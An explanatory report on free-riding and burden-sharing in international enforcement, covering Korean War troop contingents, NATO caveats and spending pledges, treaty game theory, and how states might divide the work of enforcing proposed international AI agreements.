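Organisers can refuse contingents below a certain size. In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs asked General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, what he wanted from other countries. According to Korean War Online's *Bolstering the Forces*, he replied that each country should send at least a reinforced battalion of about 1,000 men, mainly infantry, with its own artillery. He planned to attach these battalions to American divisions. Supply and other service units could be smaller if they were large enough to use immediately.

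Hickerson gives the Joint Chiefs' preferred minimum as a regimental combat team or brigade, which is several thousand soldiers. The Americans accepted smaller contingents mainly for political reasons. In July 1953 a committee reporting to the US National Security Council still favoured battalions or larger units but promised "sympathetic consideration to smaller offers" in special circumstances. The minimum was therefore negotiable, unlike the eighty-gun minimum of 1842, which was an obligation.

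MacArthur's number seems to have influenced what governments sent. By the US Army's count, France, Greece, Ethiopia, Colombia and Thailand each had about 1,000 to 1,300 people in Korea at the armistice. A battalion is a natural unit to send in any case, but the fact that five contingents were so close to his number suggests that some governments were aiming at it.

A minimum can also become a target for states that might have done more. The Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Accepts Turkey’s Offer To Send Force Of 4500 to Korea* (1950) reported that Washington had accepted about 4,000 troops from Thailand and about 5,000 from the Philippines. At the armistice, Thailand had about 1,300 troops in Korea and the Philippines had about 1,500. Both countries may have had other reasons for sending fewer, including the cost, but a state that has met the stated minimum can more easily justify refusing requests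 for more.

The Americans were not very good at predicting who would be useful. In July, the Joint Chiefs listed both Turkey and the Philippines as unwanted, a month before Washington accepted their offers. The Turkish brigade's heavy losses show that it did not stay out of danger, though they don't measure how well it fought.

Rejected offers also make free-riders harder to identify. When a government offered troops that the Joint Chiefs did not want, American officials were to welcome the offer in public and then discuss its details at such length that it came to nothing. Merchant explains that the aim was to avoid giving offence. About 10,000 individuals also volunteered at American embassies in Latin America, but the Defense Department found no practical way to use them. A state missing from the list of contributors may have been unwilling to help, or American officials may have stalled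 its offer. Bolivia could be such a case.

### Joint units, money and equipment

Luxembourg's platoon of 43 avoided most of the trouble of a separate contingent because it joined a company of the Belgian battalion, trained in a Belgian camp and sailed on a Belgian ship. A United Nations photograph caption, *Belgian Battalion in Korea*, gives the battalion's strength as 600, including the 43 Luxembourgers. The battalion was still well short of MacArthur's minimum, and the United Nations Command says that South Korean soldiers brought it up to strength.

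The American command had to deal with one battalion instead of two contingents, and Belgium did the rest of the work. This is the main attraction of joint units, which Bellamy and Williams saw becoming more common in UN peacekeeping. They work best for neighbours that share a language and have time to train together. Combining platoons from five countries that had never worked together, a week before departure, would move the coordination problem from headquarters to the front line. The partners also have to agree on what happens if one government withdraws, because a battalion that loses its only engineers may have to stop work.

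Norway offered commercial shipping for Korea, Thailand offered rice, Chile copper and Nicaragua rubber. The Joint Chiefs were interested in the ships and in using harbours and airports, but Merchant expected them to have no military use for any of the commodities, so rice and medicine would have to go to civilian relief.

Money is easier to combine than troops. Ten states that each give $1 million can pay for one properly equipped unit, whereas ten groups of eight officers cannot form one. The American committee of 1953 wanted countries that could afford it to pay for other countries' supplies as well as their own. It also proposed giving supplies to willing states at whatever price they could pay, because the existing rule that each state repay the United States had kept some poorer countries out. The Defense Department objected that countries already paying would probably stop, and that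 the United States might seem to be hiring mercenaries. For a small state, a payment also attracts less notice than soldiers and gives it no officers at headquarters, so a government that wants influence will prefer to send people.

### When a large contingent may not act

A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on what its contingent may do or where it may go. In the spring of 2006, a Norwegian-led reconstruction team came under attack during a riot in Meymana, in north-western Afghanistan. The Norwegians were outgunned and called for help. *NATO at War* (2014) reports that ISAF had other troops nearby, notably Germans, but its commanders could not send them because of caveats. A single platoon with permission to come would have helped the Norwegians more that day than a large contingent that had to stay where it was.

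We can add this to the earlier invented calculation. If a contingent has *n* people, is allowed to do a share *a* of the mission's tasks, and takes up the time of 15 others, it adds the equivalent of *a* × *n* − 15 people.

| Contingent | People (n) | Share of tasks allowed (a) | Addition to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, heavily restricted | 800 | 0.1 | 65 |
| Small, unrestricted | 150 | 1 | 135 |
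| Tiny, unrestricted | 10 | 1 | −5 |

The average understates the worst effect of restrictions, since in an emergency a contingent is either allowed to come or not. But the formula undervalues restricted troops who can take over a necessary job. If 800 soldiers who are not allowed to leave the capital guard its airport, 800 others can serve in the provinces. Once the safe jobs are filled, however, another restricted battalion adds very little.

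Caveats were a problem in Afghanistan well before Meymana. A witness who had been with ISAF in Kabul in 2004 called them "a huge problem" in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He also said they were completely legitimate, because governments in an alliance keep control of their own forces and the commander must work within their limits. McInnis, who worked on ISAF at the Pentagon, recalls that American officials persuaded many countries to send more forces. Soldiers in Afghanistan soon reported that caveats and incompatible equipment made some of the new contingents so hard to absorb that they distracted from operations. NATO therefore gained less than its success in getting states past the token level suggests.

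UN missions have the same difficulty. The Aspen Institute (2023) suggests that the developing countries that send most of the troops attach few or no caveats and may have to accept more casualties. Western governments tend to be more cautious. Some restrictions are also not listed, as when the Swedish government stopped part of a Nordic battalion from going to Srebrenica.

Banning caveats would probably lead some governments to send no troops, because a parliament may agree to send soldiers only to a quiet province. Requiring governments to declare their caveats before a force deploys is more practical, because commanders can then place the troops accordingly and count them only for the tasks they are allowed to do. A government could still add a restriction later, but the change would be visible.

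### Questions to ask about a small offer

1. Which task would go undone, or take much longer, if these people stayed at home?
2. Who will supply, transport, protect and translate for them, and how much of those people's time will it take?
3. What may they not do, and would their officers need permission from home in an emergency?
4. How many suitable people could the state spare, and what is it already giving in money, bases or other missions?
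5. Would it join another country's unit, or pay for part of one, if the organisers gave it public credit and access to the same information?
6. If this is a first step, what has the government agreed to send next, and by what date?

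## Keeping contributions up after the agreement is signed

A government that agrees to send more people by a certain date can change its mind before then. No outside authority can force it to comply, and a state can usually leave a treaty by giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that members must prefer staying to leaving and must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

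Barrett thinks a treaty that can stop members from leaving can easily prevent smaller breaches. The worst thing a member can plausibly do is behave as if it had never joined, and lesser offences need only lesser punishments. But punishing usually harms the states that do it, and a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would harm them a lot.

### Why only four of ten states contribute

In this invented example, each of ten states can pay 3.5 for a unit of enforcement that is worth 1 to every state. If all ten pay, each receives 10, a net gain of 6.5.

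| States contributing | Gain to each contributor | Gain to each other state | What a contributor would gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

Three contributors would each lose 0.5, so they would rather stop. A member of a group of four therefore stays, because if it left, the other three would stop contributing and it would get nothing. A member of a group of five does better by leaving, because the other four carry on and it gains 4 instead of 1.5. Members of larger groups also do better by leaving, so only the group of four is stable. The ten states then gain 26 in total, when they could have gained 65.

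Barrett adds that cooperation is often harder when there is more to gain from it. If each unit were worth 1.5 to every state, three contributors would be enough to make a profit, so the stable group would shrink to three. Together, the states would then get 34.5 of a possible 115, or 30 per cent, down from 40 per cent.

Negotiators can get all ten states to sign by asking less of each. Barrett calls the result a consensus treaty and warns that its members still free-ride, because every member provides too little. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, find a similar trade-off in a model where a leading state decides how much to demand from its partners. A very large leading state gathers a small group that contributes a lot, while a weaker one gathers a broad group that contributes little.

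### Refusing to start until everyone joins

If the treaty takes effect only once all ten states join, each state chooses between a payoff of 6.5 and nothing, so each has a good reason to join. The Brahimi panel's proposal to leave resolutions in draft until governments had pledged enough troops would have worked in much the same way.

The rule works only if the other nine are willing to stop. If the tenth state refuses, the nine can still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth knows this. The nine can also rewrite the rule. By 1999 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, had renegotiated it several times in ten years.

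The threat to hold off enforcement until every state signs is weakest when enforcement is urgent. States negotiating a routine inspection scheme can wait a year for the last signature without losing much. But when a treaty-breaker is three months from finishing a weapon, if the states that have signed wait, they may lose everything they hoped to gain. A state that wants to avoid contributing can therefore delay signing as the deadline approaches.

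The nine could pay the tenth to join. It would need at least 2.5, or about 0.28 from each of them, and they would still gain, because its contribution is worth 1 to each. But every state would then prefer to hold out for payment. Barrett concludes that such payments alone do almost nothing to increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain.

States are more likely to believe a minimum when a smaller effort would be useless, as with a blockade that fails unless it closes every route. The organisers should therefore set the minimum at the level below which the operation would fail. If they set it higher, states will expect them to accept less.

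### What it costs to make the tenth state pay

If nine states contribute and the tenth does not, the tenth gains 9. It would gain 6.5 by contributing, so the others have to make it lose more than 2.5 if it refuses. The table shows how much each of the nine would lose if they had to carry out any of five remedies. The figures for reserved benefits and trade penalties are further assumptions.

| Remedy | Cost to each of the nine | Loss to the tenth |
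|---|---|---|
| Publish everyone's contributions | Almost nothing | Embarrassment |
| Hold back a third of their own contributions | 1.8 | 3 |
| Stop altogether | 5.5 | 9 |
| Reserve the benefits for contributors | 0.5 | 9 |
| Restrict trade with the tenth | 0.1 | 3 |

Publishing each state's contribution is the obvious first step because it takes so little effort, but it works only on governments that care about their reputation. Nine states can also hold back a third of their contributions until the tenth contributes. This is a form of matching, in which states promise to give more if another state gives. Once the tenth contributes, the nine restore three units between them, so the tenth gains 4 units and gives up 3.5. Matching is less drastic than stopping contributions altogether, but the nine still have to convince the tenth that they would accept less enforcement if it refused.

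States cannot reserve benefits for contributors where enforcement is a public good, even though this looks like the best remedy in the table. Stone and colleagues treat exclusion as always possible, but sometimes so burdensome that no state would choose it. They point out that France lost little security when de Gaulle withdrew it from NATO's military cooperation, because its allies still stood between it and the Soviet Union. A treaty organisation can reserve smaller benefits, such as posts, contracts, training and a vote, and the UN withholds the vote from members far enough in arrears. Keeping inspection reports from non-contributors would be less sensible if their customs officers need the information to stop a shipment.

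The effect of a trade penalty depends on how many states apply it. In the example, each contributor that restricts trade lowers an outsider's payoff by a third of a unit. With seven contributors the penalty is about 2.3, and an outsider still prefers to stay out. An eighth contributor raises it to about 2.7, which is enough to make the remaining two states want to join. The organisers therefore need a large group at the start before the penalty can bring in the rest.

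### When trade penalties are believable

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with bringing states into the treaty. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this worked too. The threat was believable mainly because production could move to countries outside the treaty, so members protected what they had achieved by blocking imports from those countries.

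For most kinds of contribution to enforcement, restricting trade with a country that doesn't contribute is simply a cost to the countries that do. A country that sends no patrol ships, for example, doesn't take business away from those that send them. Export controls are different because a state that keeps selling a banned component wins customers from the states that have stopped, and companies in those states will demand action.

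Barrett also thinks that only free-riders can fairly be penalised, and some states outside a treaty are not free-riders because they have no interest in what it protects. The Montreal Protocol met this objection partly by having rich members cover poorer members' compliance costs. He also noted that the restrictions appeared to break world trade rules against discrimination, though nobody had complained by the time he wrote. He doubted that such restrictions would suit climate policy, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases and it is hard to work out how much for each import. The European Union has since begun to charge for the emissions from making a short list of imported goods, including steel and cement.

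### Who pays for the punishment?

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, a 2002 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, tested whether people will pay to punish free-riders. Students in groups of four each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common project. Each unit they put in paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor got back only 0.4. They played six rounds with punishment and six without. In the punishment rounds, each student could see what the others had given and pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member.

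In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions declined when students could not punish each other, and by the last round most gave a quarter of their money or less. When they could punish each other, contributions rose until most gave three quarters or more. Most students paid to punish somebody at least once, although nobody was grouped with the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment largely to anger at free-riders.

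Punishment in this design is itself open to free-riding. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If one keeps its 20, it ends with 44 and the other three with 24 each. If those three each spend 2 on punishment, the free-rider drops to 26, less than it would have had by contributing, but the punishers drop to 22. Any one of them could have kept 24 by leaving the punishment to the other two. The free-rider would then have finished with 32, the same as if it had contributed. If it gives more in the next round, its new partners benefit rather than those who punished it.

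States that restrict trade face the same temptation. In the ten-state example, one of the nine can quietly keep trading with the tenth and save 0.1. The remaining penalty of about 2.7 is still enough to make the tenth contribute, but if two states keep trading, the penalty falls to about 2.3, which is too small. An agreement can reduce the problem by committing members to the penalty in advance, but someone then has to punish members that break that commitment.

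Governments may not behave like these students, who were anonymous, had equal resources and saw exactly what everyone gave. A punished government can retaliate against a particular country, and it may be a customer or an ally that the punisher needs. The punisher also can't count on hurting its target three times as much as it hurts itself. Officials may be as angry as anyone at a free-rider, but they have to justify the cost of punishment to voters and exporters who are not. Still, the experiments show that a group can sustain contributions when punishers lose little and contributions are easy to see, and treaty designers can try to create both conditions.

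### What followed NATO's 2 per cent pledge

NATO has relied mainly on publicity. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, its leaders agreed to aim to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, with a fifth of defence spending going to equipment. NATO (2026) publishes each member's figures every year using a common definition. In The Hague in 2025, the allies raised the target to 5 per cent by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption. The allies also agreed to submit annual plans and to review the target in 2029.

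| | 2014 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies at 2 per cent or more | 3 of 27 | 7 of 29 | 28 of 31 | 30 of 31 |
| European allies' and Canada's spending, as % of their combined income | 1.4 | – | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Their share of all NATO spending (%) | 31 | 32 | 41 | 43 |

In March 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, wrote that every ally had reported reaching 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research institute ICDS, explains that the revised figures in July used actual spending instead of plans, and put the Czech Republic at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. Because a government can win praise for a budget it never spends, publicity is more useful if the organisation later checks what was spent.

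Like the eighty guns of 1842, the figures also measure effort rather than results. For example, NATO counts the pensions of retired soldiers as defence spending, although they add nothing to its current forces. The equipment target partly makes up for this. The average ally devoted 13 per cent of its defence spending to equipment in 2014 and nearly 32 per cent in 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

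### The pledge, Russia and American pressure

The timing suggests that the pledge was not the main cause of the increase. According to CSIS's figures, the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 per cent after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The 2 per cent target was the same in both periods, but spending grew by about 3.6 per cent a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and 15 per cent a year afterwards. Russia's actions may also explain much of the earlier growth, because its seizure of Crimea prompted the pledge.

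Location supports the same conclusion. The table's 2026 estimates come from *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP on core* (Bayer, 2026), and its growth figures come from The Insider, a Russian news site, which took them from NATO's report.

| Ally | Core defence spending in 2026 (% of national income) | Growth since 2014 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 | 777 |
| Latvia | 4.92 | 536 |
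| Poland | 4.68 | 284 |
| Greece | 3.65 | 95 |
| United States | 3.17 | 14 |
| Germany | 2.69 | 155 |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 | 42 |
| France | 2.22 | 39 |
| Italy | 2.1 | 108 |
| Belgium | 2.0 | 148 |

All these governments accepted the same defence spending target in 2014, so the target cannot explain why Lithuania's spending grew about twenty times as much as France's. Nearness to Russia explains much of the difference, but it does not explain spending by Greece, whose traditional rival is Turkey, a fellow NATO member.

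The best evidence that the target mattered comes from the lowest spenders. ICDS finds that twelve allies only just passed 2 per cent in 2025. Fear of Russia might persuade Belgium to spend more, but it would not explain stopping at 2.0 per cent. A government that stops there is probably trying to satisfy its allies. Some of these governments may also have reclassified existing spending, since NATO's report does not explain how each one reached the figure. The target seems to have raised the lowest spenders to an agreed minimum, while the countries that felt most threatened went far beyond it.

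The effect of American pressure is harder to isolate, because President Trump was pressing the allies while the war in Ukraine continued. Their spending grew by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, compared with about 13 per cent a year in the two years before. His return to office may have contributed to the faster growth, but weapons ordered after the invasion would also have been arriving by then. In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the campaign for burden sharing "appears to be working", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift* (2026). He was running the campaign, so his opinion is not independent evidence.

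The Hague target will be a better test of a pledge's effect. Five allies are likely to pass 3.5 per cent in 2026, and NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) lists 17 as likely to meet the 1.5 per cent target. Together, the European allies and Canada still need to spend about another 1 per cent of national income on core defence. If the war in Ukraine ends and spending continues to rise in countries far from Russia, the pledge will deserve more of the credit.

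The United States has also threatened a kind of matching. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that American "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other members met their targets. CSIS thinks he may have meant contributions to NATO's common funds, which pay for joint operations and the command structure. The American share in 2025 was nearly €700 million, about 15 per cent of the €4.6 billion total. Withholding it would save less than a thousandth of the American defence budget, and would hurt members that spend heavily on defence for their size, such as Lithuania, as well as those that spend less, such as Belgium.

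### Losing control of partners that do more

The political scientist Brian Blankenship argues in *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, published in The National Interest, that a leading state does not always want its allies to contribute as much as they can. An ally with strong forces needs less protection, so it can ignore the leading state's wishes or leave the alliance. The leading state therefore has to choose between saving money and keeping control over its allies.

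Blankenship therefore expects medium-sized allies to face the most pressure, because very small allies have little to give and the largest could manage alone if they armed fully. He also expects the leading state to push harder when its own resources are short and the common enemy looks dangerous. He thinks unequal shares in American alliances are largely Washington's choice. This goes further than Lanoszka's point that the allies' limited forces suited the United States during the Cold War, and it conflicts with Olson and Zeckhauser's view that the largest member gets little from bargaining. Blankenship finds that American pressure often succeeds when Washington is willing to use it.

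His theory is hard to test, because a government that does not press an ally may be protecting its influence or may have other priorities. American policy in 2026 does show both aims, getting allies to contribute more and keeping influence over them. Hegseth wants Europe to take primary responsibility for its conventional defence. Yet Khalid (2026) notes in *NATO 3.0*, an opinion article, that the United States is keeping NATO's top command even as a European or Canadian officer takes over its support mission for Ukraine, and that Congress has written that arrangement into law.

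A state that leads the enforcement of a treaty faces a trade-off when its partners buy their own satellites. They can share the cost of watching for violations, but they can also examine the evidence themselves and decide that no breach has occurred. The leading state may regret this, but it gives the other members a safeguard against enforcement on false evidence, which may be worth the cost of the satellites.

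### Threatening to leave, or leaving

Defense Priorities' *Achieving burden-sharing* (2025) compares two ways for the United States to make allies spend more on defence. It can make protection conditional on higher spending, or it can withdraw troops regardless. Conditional support requires allies to believe that the threat is real, that losing protection would harm them, and that the United States will stay if they comply. The size of the harm matters most. In an invented example, a border state faces a 5 per cent chance of losing protection worth 400. This expected loss of 20 is enough to make it spend 15 more on defence. For a distant ally whose protection is worth 40, the same chance gives an expected loss of 2.

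Some evidence suggests that such threats work. In the early 1970s President Nixon told NATO officials that higher allied spending would help him resist demands in Congress to bring troops home, and West Germany in particular spent more. But governments have to renegotiate conditional support whenever circumstances change, and allies may come to regard repeated threats as bluffs. They may also suspect that once they can defend themselves, the Americans will leave anyway.

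Withdrawing troops proves the threat is real, but it also gives up the United States' bargaining leverage. A gradual withdrawal gives allies a reason to delay their own preparations in the hope of stopping it, while a sudden one may leave a gap that an enemy can exploit. Allies that lose protection may also want nuclear weapons. Threats and withdrawals can work together, as they did in South Korea. The United States withdrew a division there in 1971 and threatened to withdraw more, and the country moved towards self-reliance.

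Defense Priorities considers conditional support and troop withdrawal about equally effective in most cases, but admits that there is little evidence comparing them directly. The argument for trying conditional support first is that a government can still withdraw troops if the threat fails, whereas sending them back is much harder. Withdrawal makes more sense where allies are sure that the United States would never leave, or where there is little danger and they have time to adjust. Neither method will do much to persuade a country that feels safe, which limits their use in treaty enforcement. A protector that wanted help enforcing a weapons ban would have to threaten to withdraw its military support, and might weaken the alliance to gain only a few inspectors.

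The American review of troops in Europe has so far followed the conditional approach. In September 2026 the options included withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of roughly 80,000 troops. By November allies expected a cut of about 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). People familiar with the discussions said the number fell because Washington was pleased with the increase in allied spending and needed the European bases for its war with Iran. Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026) reports that allies now expect a decision only in the new year. If higher spending brought the number down, the allies have learned that spending more helps keep American troops in Europe. But if the need for bases did, the next threat to withdraw will worry them less, because they have learned that the United States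 has its own reasons to stay.

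## Sharing the enforcement of an international AI agreement

No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system its members may build, so states have no shared enforcement to free-ride on. But researchers have drafted such agreements, with clauses on who would pay, who would inspect and who would act against a violator. These drafts show where states could leave the work to others. The United States and China, which lead the development of AI, have also begun to discuss its risks.

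### What governments have agreed by November 2026

In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, their governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue, but both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover methods of testing advanced models, human control and warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

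Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Press accounts of the summit don't describe a formal session of the dialogue. The leaders will probably meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

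All of this is voluntary. Neither government has to admit an inspector, pay into a fund or punish anyone, so neither can yet leave much work to the other. The binding rules on AI are mostly domestic or regional. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that do business there, and American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The United States is acting separately, and at least partly for its own advantage. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

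Trump told a reporter that he and Xi wanted moderate regulations for safety. But VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so his government would probably accept an arrangement between two states more readily than a world agency.

### Two drafts with different paymasters

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, have written two draft agreements. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up a world agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis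 and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

Both drafts would ban the training of any new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training means adjusting a model, usually on large amounts of data, until it performs well. Both would also require monitoring of every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

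| | Book's draft treaty | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds the regular budget | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Members of the Executive Council |
| Who sits on the Executive Council | 15 states, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Who adopts the budget | A conference of all parties | The Council, by consensus |
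| Who carries out inspections | Staff of a new international agency | Mainly the states, with a technical body to coordinate them |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection | A majority of the Council | The whole Council |

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, states would find it hardest to avoid contributing money, because every party owes an assessed share. But the draft sets no specific penalty for arrears, not even the loss of a vote, which is the UN's weak penalty. The Council sets a floor and a ceiling on the shares by majority vote, so eight members could impose a high ceiling that the largest payer would not accept, or a low one that pushes costs onto everyone else. Because each party has one vote in the conference, many small states could also approve a large inspectorate that others pay for. That might counter large payers' preference for small budgets, but it would also give them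 a reason to stay out.

Under the later agreement, states outside the Council pay nothing. Some of them, such as Japan or Britain, would be free-riding, because they might well pay for inspections if the United States and China did not. Luxembourg probably wouldn't pay even then, so it would not be free-riding. Scher and colleagues accept some free-riding because the rules can be changed faster when fewer states can block a change. A state that joined the Council would start paying but would also gain a veto, a private benefit that may attract governments that care about control.

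In both drafts, the budget covers only part of the cost. Each party has 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, and must then update the register at least every 90 days. Each party also needs a domestic agency to police research. Most of this work falls on the countries with the most chips, and they would get no credit for it under an assessment scale.

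Other duties are so loose that a state could meet them by doing nothing. Article I of both drafts requires parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against AI development in states outside the agreement, so a government can comply simply by not interfering. Both drafts also commit each party to use the satellites and other intelligence tools "at its disposal" to verify compliance, so a country without satellites doesn't have to buy any. Unlike the eighty-gun clause of 1842, these duties don't specify an amount that other states could demand.

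Under both drafts, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help find dangerous AI work in non-member countries. The use of force is also optional. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking data centres. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Neither draft creates a joint force or names a state that must act. MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement confirms that signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories.

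The consensus rule creates another gap in the later agreement, because the United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection of its own territory, and presumably also a finding that it had failed to pay. To address this, each of the two runs its own verification effort to monitor the other, and the technical body has to give both of them everything it learns.

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to sign such an agreement at once. They sketch a possible path that begins with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The incident channel agreed in September is an early step on that path, well before states would have to divide the work of enforcement.

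### Which tasks one state could do for everyone

Enforcing an international AI agreement would involve tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres, gathering intelligence, imposing sanctions and possibly using force. How tempted each state is to do less than its share depends on how the states' efforts combine, as it does with patrols, export controls and satellite photographs.

A handful of governments could record nearly every new AI chip at the factory, because production is so concentrated. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential for making them. China would have to take part, since it has an emerging supply chain of its own. Taiwan would find it hard to sign a treaty because of its status, but it already accepts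 nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

Once the chips are sold, enforcement depends most on the least careful country. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training in about 12 days, 100 in four months, and 16 in two years. So a government that overlooks a single cluster of 1,000 could undo the work of all the others. Rich members would gain by paying for chip registers in poorer countries, but neither draft requires them to.

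At declared data centres, the efforts of different states mostly add up. An inspector from Brazil can count chips just as well as one from Canada, so each state can hope that others will send inspectors. The later agreement has an exception for medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve these runs in writing on site, so the less willing of the two governments decides how many go ahead. If one sends nobody, the training doesn't start, which inconveniences developers but does not weaken the ban.

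One strong intelligence service may be enough to find a large secret site, because facilities with more than 10,000 H100s usually have big buildings, heavy power lines and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Most states will leave the search to the United States and China. It is still useful for both countries to search separately, because a photograph that only the United States has examined may not convince China, and vice versa.

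Smaller sites are much harder to see from above, so finding them depends more on sales records, technicians and people willing to talk. Small states can help substantially by protecting whistleblowers, and both drafts oblige parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. A country that shelters one engineer from a secret project may contribute more than another with a modest satellite programme, so its budget is a poor measure of its effort.

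How well sanctions work depends on what they withhold. A few producing countries can stop most sales of advanced chips, whereas a general trade penalty needs many participants, like the eight out of ten in the earlier example. Under both drafts, states outside the agreement are not allowed to own the larger chip clusters, and members normally refuse to sell them AI chips. Members can therefore reserve access to chips for themselves, unlike safety from superintelligence.

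The access that members receive should persuade some governments to join, but it gives them little reason to help with enforcement. A member keeps its access by obeying the rules at home, whether or not it shares intelligence or joins in sanctions. Doing more earns it no extra access, just as a country that contributes more to UN peacekeeping gets the same seat at meetings. The parties could change this, for example by approving chip purchases faster for members that provide customs and electricity records.

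Only a few states could destroy a well-defended data centre, and if one of them does it, nobody else needs to. As an invented example, suppose that ten states would each lose 100 if a rogue project succeeded, and that any one of them could stop it with an attack but would lose 150 through casualties and retaliation. None would attack alone, although together they stand to lose 1,000. If each stood to lose 400 instead, any of them would attack if no other state would, but each would prefer another to do it, and they might wait too long.

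A state may also use force too soon, because it considers its own losses but ignores the harm to people near the target, and it may act on weak evidence if it is more frightened than its partners. Parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, but that promise doesn't bind states outside the agreement. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards. It decides by majority vote in the book's draft, but the later agreement requires consensus, which would probably let the United States or China block criticism of its own attack. Few states would dare to use force against either country because both have nuclear weapons, so the threat of force would mainly affect weaker countries.

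### Does the danger give every state a reason to monitor?

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues imposes no general duty to carry out surveillance. They argue that superintelligence would be such a grave threat that all parties already have a strong incentive to watch anyone capable of building it. If they are right, leaving surveillance optional does little harm.

In the free-riding model, a greater danger leads to much more monitoring but doesn't spread the work among states. If the danger is ten times greater than in the earlier example, the three states value enforcement at 600, 300 and 100 instead of 60, 30 and 10. The largest state then provides 600 units of monitoring instead of 60, and the other two still provide none. The best total rises from 100 to 1,000, so the group still falls 40 per cent short.

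The result is more favourable to the paper's argument if there is a limit to how much monitoring is useful. Suppose that 100 units are enough to watch every possible site and more would add nothing. With the higher values, each of the three states, even the smallest, would buy all 100 if the others bought none. The monitoring then gets done, but it is uncertain who pays for it. The states could still lose time waiting for one another to start, which matters if a secret project could finish within months.

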